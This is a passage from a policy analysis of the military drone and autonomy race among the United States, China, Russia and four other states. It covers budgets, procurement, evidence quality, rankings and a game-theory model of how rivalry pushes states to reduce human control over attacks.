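The restrictions are also hard to enforce, because a supplier's supplier may buy from China. Many drones on the Pentagon's list of approved models still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. In the first Drone Dominance competition, the Ukrainian firm SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entry. Ukraine also still needs Chinese parts, so buying from Ukrainian firms could solve the Pentagon's production problem while leaving it dependent on China. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds that both chambers of Congress want further bans on suppliers in the 2027 defence policy bill.

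China has used foreign manufacturers' dependence on its parts and materials to put pressure on them. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American maker of small drones, which then had to limit customers to one battery per drone. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, which lets officials delay shipments to foreign arms makers without announcing a ban. Neither step kept Chinese parts out of Russian and Ukrainian drones. Hobbyists and farmers use many of the same motors and batteries, so a trader can easily claim that the buyer is a civilian.

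Buyers get around Western export controls in much the same way. The United States and its allies dominate the market for the small Nvidia computers that run recognition software, but Russia gets them through unofficial dealers. The Tatarstan carbon-fibre plant is under American and British sanctions, and Politico has reported that it bought chemicals from a Chinese state company. Russia is expanding the plant partly to depend less on imports from China. So far, export controls seem to have made parts more expensive and slower to obtain without stopping any of these countries from building drones.

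The American government is trying to build its own supply. Its 2027 budget request included $48.8 billion for critical minerals and domestic supply chains, according to National Law Review's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. But mines and refineries take years to open, and some shortages have nothing to do with China. Blue Water Autonomy, an American company that builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that it competes for Caterpillar engines with AI data centres, which use them in generators.

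### What the American budget buys

For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon asked for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems. For 2027 it asked for more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, about three times the 2026 level, according to *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because the larger one also covers shooting drones down.

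Most of the 2027 money, $53.6 billion, was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office created to unify the Pentagon's efforts to mass-produce uncrewed systems. The threefold rise is a better guide to what the Pentagon wanted than the growth in the Group's own budget, which would have increased more than two hundredfold from $225.9 million in 2026. A Pentagon official quoted in Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* said the new line gathers "all unmanned efforts", including buying, operating and maintaining the systems and training people to use them. The Group would also have had up to five years to spend the money, which is less than $11 billion a year if spread evenly over all five.

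Congress has not approved the $53.6 billion. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains that the administration put it in a separate $350 billion package to be passed through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans who write the spending bills disliked the idea too. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from an earlier reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. It also argues that steady yearly budgets give companies the confidence to invest in new factories in a way that one large payment does not.

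Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation was probably no longer an option and said the administration would look for "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

| Money | Amount | What it covers | Position on 5 December 2026 |
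|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator, 2025 | $500 million | Fielding expendable drones | Requested; programme since absorbed |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, 2026 | $225.9 million | The Group itself | Received |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 request | $53.6 billion | All uncrewed efforts, for up to five years | Not approved |
| House spending bill, 2027 | $1 billion | The Group | Not yet law |
| Senate spending bill, 2027 | $3 billion extra | The Group's work, spread across the services | Not yet law |

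The House figure comes from MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and the Senate figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose bill has a total of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. Even the Senate's extra $3 billion is less than 6 percent of what the administration wanted for the Group. Congress could also fail to agree on any bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns of a growing risk that the Pentagon will have to run on a stopgap law for the whole year, which would largely hold spending at 2026 levels. In its policy bill, the House Armed Services Committee also cut nearly $137 million from research on uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

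None of the other six states publishes a total comparable to the American one. Alongside its 2025 defence review, the British government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems over the current parliament. Spread over five years, that is about £800 million a year, less than a tenth of what the Pentagon requested for 2026. German Defence Minister Boris Pistorius said in October 2025 that his country would spend €10 billion on drones over the following years. South Korea announces money programme by programme, while China, Russia and Israel publish overall defence budgets that do not show how much goes to uncrewed systems. Russia and China pay much less for parts and labour, so the American lead in drone spending is smaller than it looks.

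### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

The Biden administration launched Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of expendable uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. By its August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, mostly Switchblades costing about $100,000 each. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had funded it from the services' existing budgets, hoping to avoid "new bureaucracy". Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that the existing bureaucracy slowed it down. The services insisted on their usual contracts, a committee of officers without enough technical knowledge chose the drones, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and munition.

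Under President Trump, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group absorbed Replicator. At the start of July 2026, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put the Group under a new office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, along with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the counter-drone task force. According to Military Times, the office oversees uncrewed systems from development to maintenance and reports to the deputy secretary. This should prevent the split responsibility that hurt Replicator, but the services kept their large aircraft programmes, including the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft.

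On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. The US Army, Navy and other services buy weapons and train people, while separate commands fight with them. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it could do some of both, much as US Special Operations Command does. Earlier in the year he had planned only a command subordinate to an existing one. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will also set up its own component of the new command.

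The command is due by 1 October 2027. Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, are preparing for it through Project Agincourt. They are to bring troops, engineers and companies together in short development cycles and give frontline commands more say over funding. Hegseth said that systems would be chosen for purchase in quantity based on their performance in exercises and, where possible, in combat. He is plainly trying to copy Ukraine's practice of repeatedly redesigning systems based on their use in the field. But Ukrainian crews learn every day whether a drone gets through Russian jamming, while American exercises can only imitate an enemy who keeps changing his methods.

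The Pentagon is planning its Autonomous Warfare Command before securing the money and legal powers for it. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up funds were supposed to come from the reconciliation bill. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes an effort to move ahead anyway. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon wants to take proposals for the command's legal powers to Congress in December, where support looks doubtful, and to settle by early January how it will choose a commander for the president to nominate.

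Mark Cancian of CSIS doubts that one organisation can manage everything called a drone, from a $500 quadcopter to the Navy's $150 million MQ-4C reconnaissance aircraft. He expects friction with the services because they need drones for different jobs, according to newsinfo.ru's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*. The reorganisation also risks delay. By the time the command opens, responsibility for American drone buying will have moved three times in about four years, and after each move people need time to learn their new jobs.

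### Carnegie's eight bottlenecks

Steckler's August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment gives reasons to doubt that reorganising the Pentagon will be enough. Using autonomous drones as his main case, he sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

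The technical problem is worst for small drones. The best object-detection software that fits on a drone's computer performs roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory version. Better sensors or computers add weight and drain the battery, though a jet like the Fury has room for them. Steckler therefore expects the United States to have many cheap drones that people steer and far fewer large autonomous ones.

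Steckler's example of cultural inertia comes from his time as an Army aviator. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle, so some units deployed without it. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, and officers had little to gain from reporting that the idea did not work.

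Bureaucratic processes and the weak industrial base hampered Replicator. Politics also causes delays. Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, and spending the money on something better. Testing can take years. Northrop Grumman won the contract for the Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, in 2012, and it first flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to give it up in 2024.

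New equipment can also go unused because its operators do not trust it. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI update because he was unsure whether to rely on it in combat. Human oversight takes time as well. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

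Of the eight obstacles, Steckler would keep testing and human authority over the use of force, and he criticises the Pentagon for cutting its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent in 2025. The Switchblade went to Ukraine after too little testing against jamming and performed badly there. Steckler thinks a major war would remove most of the other obstacles but would not immediately produce factories or replacements for Chinese parts, so he wants the United States to start on those now.

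The study explains convincingly how each obstacle works but is weaker on how much each one matters, because it relies on interviews and personal experience and does not measure the delays. Replicator ran into several obstacles at once, so nobody can say which did the most damage. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* does support Steckler on one point. The Pentagon set up a board that could waive many of the department's rules on testing, contracting and hiring for AI, but still missed its July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority projects.

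LUCAS, a cheap long-range attack drone, is the best counterexample. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later. It had the advantage of copying the Iranian Shahed, which Russia had already shown to be effective, and nobody expected it to pick its own targets. The drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, so the contract would have paid for at most 600 to 1,500 of them. LUCAS is therefore good evidence that the United States can field a simple weapon quickly, but not that it can build one in the quantities Russia does.

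### How the other six buy

**China** has long pushed civilian companies and universities to share technology with its armed forces, a policy called military–civil fusion. The policy helps most with the early steps of adoption, because the army can draw on the world's largest drone industry for parts, engineers and assembly lines. It helps less with the later steps, because China last fought a major war in 1979 and its crews cannot tell engineers what fails in combat. They have to learn from exercises and other countries' wars.

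**Russia's** advantage is that its crews use new drones in combat every day and its factories respond to that experience. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks Ukraine still leads in several drone technologies, but that Russia has learned to copy some of them quickly and mass-produce them. Russia is also reorganising its forces quickly. The Ukrainian general Oleksandr Syrskyi says it is raising four regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries to fight Ukrainian drones, none of which were in its approved plans. Russia's weak point is its reliance on imported electronics.

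*Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, argues that shortages force America's adversaries to make more lethal choices than well-funded Western buyers do. It cites about 2,800 strikes by Russia's Lancet that open-source trackers had recorded by mid-2024. But trackers depend heavily on videos that Russian units choose to publish, and units rarely publish their misses. The count shows that Russia used the Lancet a great deal, but it is little help in judging whether shortages made it a better weapon.

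In **Israel**, soldiers' feedback reaches engineers quickly because many of the people who design weapons also use them as reservists. The army can try a converted bulldozer in Gaza and send it back for changes within weeks. But the home market is small, and Israeli companies depend on exports to pay for development.

**South Korea** is strong in batteries, electronics and vehicle production, so it is better placed than most to replace Chinese parts. It has difficulty turning prototypes into orders. Five years passed between Hanwha's armed ground robot and the army's choice of the related Arion-SMET.

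**Germany** has capable drone companies but a cautious parliament. The Bundestag's budget committee must approve every military purchase above €25 million. German politicians argued for about a decade over whether to arm drones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended most of that argument, and in 2022 they approved missiles for the country's leased Israeli Heron TPs.

The **United Kingdom** has tended to order ambitious systems and then take too long to bring them into service. In 2005 it ordered Watchkeeper, a reconnaissance drone based on an Israeli design, and spent more than £1 billion on it. The drone arrived years late, and in 2024 the government announced plans to retire it because its technology was outdated.

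## Who leads, and how good the evidence is

In April 2026 Frenkel and colleagues reported in the New York Times that the Pentagon had judged its programme for uncrewed combat aircraft to be behind China's. Their sources, three unnamed US defence and intelligence officials, said the Beijing parade of September 2025 had prompted the judgement. The officials also thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. The reporters wrote that it was unclear which country was furthest ahead overall, because many programmes were still in development and budgets were secret.

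The officials had spoken only of Chinese combat aircraft and Russian factories, but the claim became broader as others repeated it. The Russian outlet RBC reported in *NYT узнала, что в Пентагоне сочли Китай и Россию лидерами по дронам* that the Pentagon considered Russian and Chinese drone development in general to be ahead of America's.

They were probably right about the aircraft at the time of the parade. The American Vengeance had first flown only a week earlier, and the Fury had not yet flown. NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, compared the dates and thought it reasonable to suppose that China's new stealth drone was approaching deployment faster than the American designs. Two months later, China disclosed that its GJ-11 was in service.

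The gap has narrowed since then. Anduril was already building the Fury in Ohio, and General Atomics had begun manufacturing the Vengeance by the end of July 2026, according to *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026). The Fury had flown beside F-35s by September, although *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) noted that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teamwork. An F-22 pilot controlled a Fury in October, and China has shown nothing comparable. However, only China has disclosed a stealthy combat drone in service.

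Vestner and Lusenti (2023) compared the United States, China and Russia on innovation policy, doctrine and equipment, and argued that the United States led overall. They put it first on policy and equipment, with China catching up, and thought both countries were well ahead of Russia on doctrine. Scharre (2026) is less confident about the American lead. He does not put China first, but he argues that the United States will not dominate drones and AI as it once dominated stealth and precision-guided weapons, because smaller states and armed groups can now get the technology too.

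### Money

Spending shows how hard a state is trying, but the money may go into weapons that never work. China's spending is also very uncertain. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, an annual report to Congress, estimates China's total military spending in 2024 at $304 billion to $377 billion, which is 32 to 63 percent above the $231 billion Beijing announced. The $73 billion range is more than five times what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026, so China could be spending far more or far less than the United States on military robots, and the total would not show which.

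Narrower estimates have the same problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed public Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020 and found that about 1.9 percent concerned AI or autonomy. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* concludes that China probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems, but this is only a minimum. Frenkel and colleagues cite researchers who think China spends about as much as the United States.

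Vestner and Lusenti relied partly on market forecasts that China would spend more on ground robots than the United States by 2025 ($466 million against $385 million) and that the American market would triple. But in 2025 the US Army stopped its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, and the market has so few buyers that one such cancellation can make a forecast wrong.

China and the United States have opposite reasons to distort these figures. Beijing wants its rise to look peaceful, so it gains from announcing less than it spends. The Pentagon gains from a high estimate of Chinese spending because it uses China's strength to justify its own budget. Large American budget requests can also look like strength before Congress has approved them, as the $53.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group did.

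### Papers, patents and projects

Research papers show what scientists are working on, often years before a weapon appears. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), Seth Hosford calls data from China's civilian drone industry and research institutes a "treasure trove" for anyone trying to predict China's military drones. His best example is batteries, where he thinks China is far ahead. A May 2026 paper describes a possible way to make lithium-sulphur batteries work. If the method succeeds, a battery of the same weight could hold much more energy, so a drone could fly further or carry more.

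Many promising batteries never leave the laboratory. Engineers in other countries can also read openly published papers. The most sensitive military work does not appear in journals, so a country that keeps more of its research secret will look weaker than it is.

Universities reward researchers for publishing, and for years Chinese local governments subsidized patents, which increased filings. A high count of papers or patents may therefore partly reflect these incentives. Vestner and Lusenti used a research ranking by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute as a sign that China leads in new technologies, including some with uses in military robots. The ranking is reasonable evidence of scientific strength, but it shows little about whether China's army has a working robot.

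Vestner and Lusenti also used a 2020 count of civilian and military robotics projects, in which the United States and the United Kingdom stood out. A state can rank high in such a count by starting many projects, even if it finishes none of them. Britain has cancelled several drones and still has no jet wingman in service.

### Procurement notices

The Chinese army publishes many of its smaller purchases to attract bids from companies that have not worked with it before. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, others concerned drone swarms that could find, track and jointly attack targets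 by themselves.

Officers wrote these procurement notices to get equipment, not to impress foreigners, so the notices are more trustworthy evidence than a military parade. But an officer who asks for software to control 80 aircraft probably does not have it yet, and the company that wins the contract may fail to deliver it. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. They had no access to classified documents, and because the notices are no longer online, other analysts cannot easily check their interpretation.

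CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identifies 1,560 winning organisations in 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from the same two years. This is good evidence that China's military buys AI from a wide range of suppliers, but it does not show how many of the products worked or how many reached ordinary units.

The notices also make some American claims of a lead look weaker. Probasco found China trying to copy the Joint Fires Network, an American program meant to link sensors and weapons around the world. In a passage from the New York Times article, reprinted in World Trade Scanner's *AI Controlled Drones Boom in World Market*, she suggests that claims about the Maven targeting software may be overstated, and that much of the American advantage comes from the amount of data and the skill of the users. She adds, "I suspect that China already has something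 like it." The notices alone cannot confirm her suspicion.

### Parades and state television

China's government said that all the weapons in the September 2025 parade came from "currently active main battle systems", according to the defence intelligence company Janes. Janes thought China appeared to be confirming that specialised air force and navy units had adopted the drones on display. But TWZ's *China Unveils Large Unmanned Stealth Fighter Design During Military Parade* says that one of them, a tailless jet about the size of China's J-10 fighter, might have been either flyable or "a very authentic mock-up". If it was a mock-up, the government's statement was false for at least that aircraft.

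A parade reliably shows what a government wants others to believe it has, and it can also reveal a design's size and purpose. Asia Society's *China's Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout* identifies two very large uncrewed submarines, the HSU-100 and the minelaying AJX-002, but the parade does not show whether either has ever laid a mine.

Chinese television's account of the GJ-11 drone's first live-fire test shows how a small success can be exaggerated. In November 2026, Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* reported a "first-round hit" by the crew. The commentator Zhang Xuefeng went further there, saying the drone had achieved combat capability the moment its munitions struck the target. One hit cannot show that, because a weapon that misses half the time would still hit with its first shot in half of such tests, and the audience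 might never hear about the misses.

State media can still be useful when they report something unflattering, such as the GJ-11's dependence on operators in a ground cabin, because they had little reason to invent it.

The Pentagon has likewise made a judgement against its own interest, which is to portray China as a threat. Its 2025 report found that the AI features advertised at the 2024 Zhuhai air show were either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks. Operators generally still had to set fixed targets beforehand, fly the systems remotely or give them extensive instructions. According to FlightGlobal, the Pentagon had found a year earlier that China's air force was rapidly closing the gap in producing and fielding uncrewed aircraft. Both findings can be true, since a country may build good airframes faster than good software. Neither covers the aircraft China has revealed since.

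### Factories and units

Factory output is better evidence than a display because it shows that a state can make a weapon repeatedly. China has the clearest lead on this measure. Frenkel and colleagues conclude that its manufacturing strength lets it produce autonomous weapons at a scale the Pentagon cannot match. But they base this on China's civilian industry, because nobody outside China knows its military output.

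The American officials' view that Russia leads in factories for advanced drones is plausible, given the expansion of the carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan and the number of Gerans Russia launches. But officials on both sides of the war have reasons to give large numbers, Russians to show strength and Ukrainians to win aid. Even the Russian figures differ slightly. RBC says the army received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, while Putin said the country built about 1.4 million. Imports might explain the difference, or the higher figure may have been rounded up.

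A count of finished drones also doesn't show who made their most important parts. Bondar examined data on 705 components useful for AI that Ukraine recovered from Russian uncrewed systems. US-based companies made 69 percent of the memory, 57 percent of the processors and 38 percent of the sensors. China supplied less than 9 percent of the components. The United States therefore leads in the chips inside Russia's self-guiding drones, but this gives it little power over those drones while Russia can still buy the chips through dealers.

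Units in service are harder to fake over a long period than a parade, because crews have to train, aircraft have to fly and satellites can photograph the base. But a unit in service may have three drones or 60, and half may be waiting for repairs. China has not disclosed the size of its GJ-11 fleet. The US Air Force declined to say how many aircraft its first production contracts covered, according to Military Times. New organisations are even weaker evidence. RBC reports that Russia created a separate uncrewed systems force in autumn 2025, and the United States plans its own command by October 2027, but we can infer little about the quality of either from Russia's earlier start.

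### Combat experience

China's military robots have not been through combat, which is the hardest test. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, China's senior leaders are well aware that their military has not fought in decades and has never fought with its present equipment and organisation. In 2020, Elsa Kania warned in a report published by the Brookings Institution that nobody could assess the maturity of China's autonomous weapons with high confidence. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for the UN's disarmament research institute, repeats her warning. China has shown many more systems since 2020, but has still shown none in combat.

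In November 2026, writers in the Chinese military's newspaper argued that drone warfare is too fast for their own chain of command, and pointed to Delta, the software Ukrainian units use to share a live picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let junior officers make more decisions themselves, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). Probasco and her co-authors found that the Chinese military sees AI decision-support systems partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. If its officers have to wait for permission from above, China could strike later than an opponent even with better drones.

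Experience from one war only partly applies to another. Russian crews have learned to fly small drones over trenches a few kilometres away, which would help little in a naval war around Taiwan. American forces have decades of experience with large armed drones, yet the Switchblade did badly against Russian jamming. China studies other countries' wars and trains against "blue forces" that imitate American equipment and tactics. These exercises are of some use, but they can include only situations that the officers designing them anticipate.

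Combat records are also biased. Armies publish videos of hits far more readily than misses, and a manufacturer can advertise a weapon as "combat proven" after a handful of strikes. Wreckage is more reliable because its owner did not choose to release it, so outsiders know more about the computer in a crashed V2U than about the software of a Chinese jet that has been shown in public.

### Leaks and the missile gap

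Officials who speak to reporters may know about secret satellite images, intercepted messages and spies' reports, but readers learn only the conclusion. They cannot tell whether the three officials in the New York Times were describing a formal assessment or a few offices' informal impressions of a parade, or how confident the analysts were. The Pentagon also had a budget request to defend at the time, which is another reason to want other evidence.

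American officials have been wrong about such a lead before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence forecast hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Air Force analysts, whose service wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". Satellite photographs then showed that there was no such gap and that the United States was ahead. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States.

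The mistake came from judging what the Soviet Union had built by what it might build. The same mistake is easy to make with a Chinese drone on a truck, and it may be harder to correct today. Satellites can photograph a missile launcher or a new drone factory, but not the software that determines whether a drone waits for an operator. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped create Project Maven, worries that each side feels the other is hiding something.

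Observers can also underestimate a rival, as Vestner and Lusenti did with Russia in 2023. The missile gap is therefore a reason to distrust confident claims about rivals, including claims that they are behind.

### How the weights choose the winner

Who leads depends partly on how much each strength counts, so even perfect evidence would not settle the question. This table scores three invented states out of ten for technology, production and combat use. The last three columns give their averages, first with equal weights, then with half the weight on one measure and a quarter on each of the others.

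| State | Technology | Production | Combat use | Equal weights | Half on technology | Half on production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.00 | **6.75** | 5.50 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 2 | 6.00 | 6.25 | **6.75** |
| C | 4 | 6 | 9 | **6.33** | 5.75 | 6.25 |

Each state comes first once, although none of the scores has changed. When technology gets half the weight, for example, A gets 4.5 points for technology, 1 for production and 1.25 for combat use, for a total of 6.75.

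Small scoring errors can matter as much as the weights. If C's combat score were 8 instead of 9, all three states would tie at 6 points under equal weights. Ranking C first therefore requires reliably telling an 8 from a 9, and the evidence about real states is much too rough for that.

The right weights, and therefore who leads, depend on the war a planner has in mind. In a long land war where each side loses thousands of drones a day, production should count heavily. In a short war far out at sea, a few hundred aircraft that can find ships despite jamming might matter more than a million small quadcopters that cannot reach the ships. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, goes further in The Indian Express and compares AI to electricity, which also transformed armies without anyone calling it an arms race.

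### Where a ranking is possible

In uncrewed combat jets, the United States and China are ahead of Britain, Germany and South Korea on every public sign of progress beyond test flights, from weapon tests to production, so the ranking is the same however those signs are weighted. Only a large secret programme would change it. China almost certainly has the greatest capacity to build small drones, and Russia has used far more self-guiding strike drones in combat than any of the other six.

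The data are not sufficient to rank the United States, China and Russia overall. The United States has the best-documented jets and the broadest range of systems, China has the manufacturing capacity, and Russia has daily combat experience. The data also do not show whether American or Chinese software is better at flying or choosing targets, because neither country has published tests that outsiders could compare. The evidence on naval systems is too thin to rank even the two largest programmes.

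Israel, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom also can't be ranked, because there is no sensible way to compare Israel's converted bulldozers in Gaza with a British minehunting boat or a German strike drone made for export. Vestner and Lusenti expected medium-sized and small powers to lead in some niches, and Israel's bulldozers fit that expectation.

The table below gives the furthest stage each state has publicly reached with any system of a given type. The stage does not measure quality, so a crude explosive boat that has hit a ship is at a later stage than an advanced submarine still in trials. High confidence means contracts, wreckage or repeated outside observation support the judgement. Medium means most of the evidence comes from the state or the manufacturer but fits what outsiders have seen. Low means the judgement rests on a display, a sales claim or the absence of any public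 sign of a system.

| State | Self-guiding strike drones | Uncrewed combat jets | Ground robots | Uncrewed vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Combat use (high) | Series production (high) | Service, mostly unarmed (high) | Small craft in service, large ones in trials (medium) |
| China | Service (medium) | Service (medium) | Reported service (low) | Large submarines displayed, service unclear (low) |
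| Russia | Combat use in large numbers (high) | Flights over Ukraine (high) | Combat use (high) | Combat use of an explosive boat (medium) |
| Israel | Service (high) | None shown (low) | Combat use (high) | Service (high) |
| South Korea | Service, with imported Harpys (medium) | Prototype (medium) | Chosen for production (high) | Prototypes (medium) |
| Germany | Made by industry, own service unclear (low) | Test flights of a demonstrator, Barracuda, from 2006 (medium) | Exported to Ukraine, few at home (medium) | Service in mine clearing (medium) |
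| United Kingdom | Bought for Ukraine (medium) | Test flights of a demonstrator, Taranis, from 2013 (high) | Service in bomb disposal (high) | Service in minehunting (medium) |

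## How rivalry presses states to reduce human control

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) credits John Herz with coining the term in 1950 and Robert Jervis with analysing the problem in 1978. The dilemma can arise even if neither side wants a war. If China speeds up its air defences to protect its coast, American planners must expect their aircraft to have less time to react, and whatever they buy in response will worry Chinese planners.

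Making a rival less safe can deter an attack, but it becomes a problem when the rival's response cancels the gain or leaves both sides worse off. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly because it feared French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides then suffered from a weapon that gave neither army much of an advantage.

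A state that would rather have people approve every attack might drop that requirement because it expects to lose to a rival without one. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

Autonomy makes the dilemma worse because it is hard to see from outside. As Just Security points out, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use. A rival cannot see which rules the operators follow, and those rules can change overnight, so a cautious rival will plan for full autonomy. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which is stronger and both expect to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,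 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes this point mainly about far more advanced AI, but it also applies to drone software.

### When delegating pays

A simple model shows when fear of a rival is enough to change what a state does. Two states each choose whether to keep human approval of attacks or delegate the decision to software. A state that delegates alone gains *a* from being faster. A state that keeps approval while its rival delegates loses *b* from being slower. A state that delegates always loses *c* from accidents, such as attacks on civilians or its own troops. If both delegate, neither is faster, so each just loses *c*.

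The table shows one state's result for each pair of choices, with the values for *a* = 1, *b* = 5 and *c* = 3 in brackets.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps approval** | 0 (0) | −*b* (−5) |
| **State delegates** | *a* − *c* (−2) | −*c* (−3) |

With these numbers, each state does best by matching the other. A state that delegates alone loses more from accidents than it gains from speed. But being the slower side is even worse, so a state that is sure its rival will delegate should delegate too.

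A state is rarely sure, so its choice depends on *p*, the probability it gives to its rival delegating. Keeping approval costs it *pb* on average. Delegating brings it (1 − *p*)*a* − *c*, because it enjoys the extra speed only if the rival has kept approval, but always pays for accidents. When *b* exceeds *c* and *c* exceeds *a*, delegating is the better choice only if

*p* > (*c* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

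With the numbers above, the threshold is (3 − 1) / (5 − 1), or one half, so a state that thinks its rival will probably keep human approval should keep it too.

If better software reduces the loss from accidents from 3 to 2, the threshold falls to one quarter. Suppose each state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other will delegate. When the loss is 3, both keep human approval and each ends up with 0. When it is 2, both delegate and each ends up with −2. Safer weapons leave both states worse off because they reduce accidents enough for each state to choose delegation, but not enough to make delegation worthwhile when both do it.

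The result is worse if *a* and *b* both exceed *c*. If *a* is 4, *b* is still 5 and *c* is still 3, a state that delegates gets 1 instead of 0 when its rival keeps human approval, and −3 instead of −5 when its rival delegates. Each state therefore delegates whatever it believes about the other, and both get −3 when they could have had 0 by keeping approval. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone can't solve it, because even a state that fully trusts its rival does better by delegating.

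Scholars disagree about which kind of dilemma best describes such rivalry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that, in the related debate over a race to build superintelligence, some describe a prisoner's dilemma and others a "trust dilemma", in which states would rather hold back and race only because they expect others to. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle such choices, includes an example about autonomous weapons written as a prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs were chosen to produce that structure, so the example is not evidence that real defence ministers face the same ones.

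Dasdan cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence that competition overwhelms restraint, since both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But more drones does not mean less human control. Both countries were also already at war, so neither could have kept the peace by holding back.

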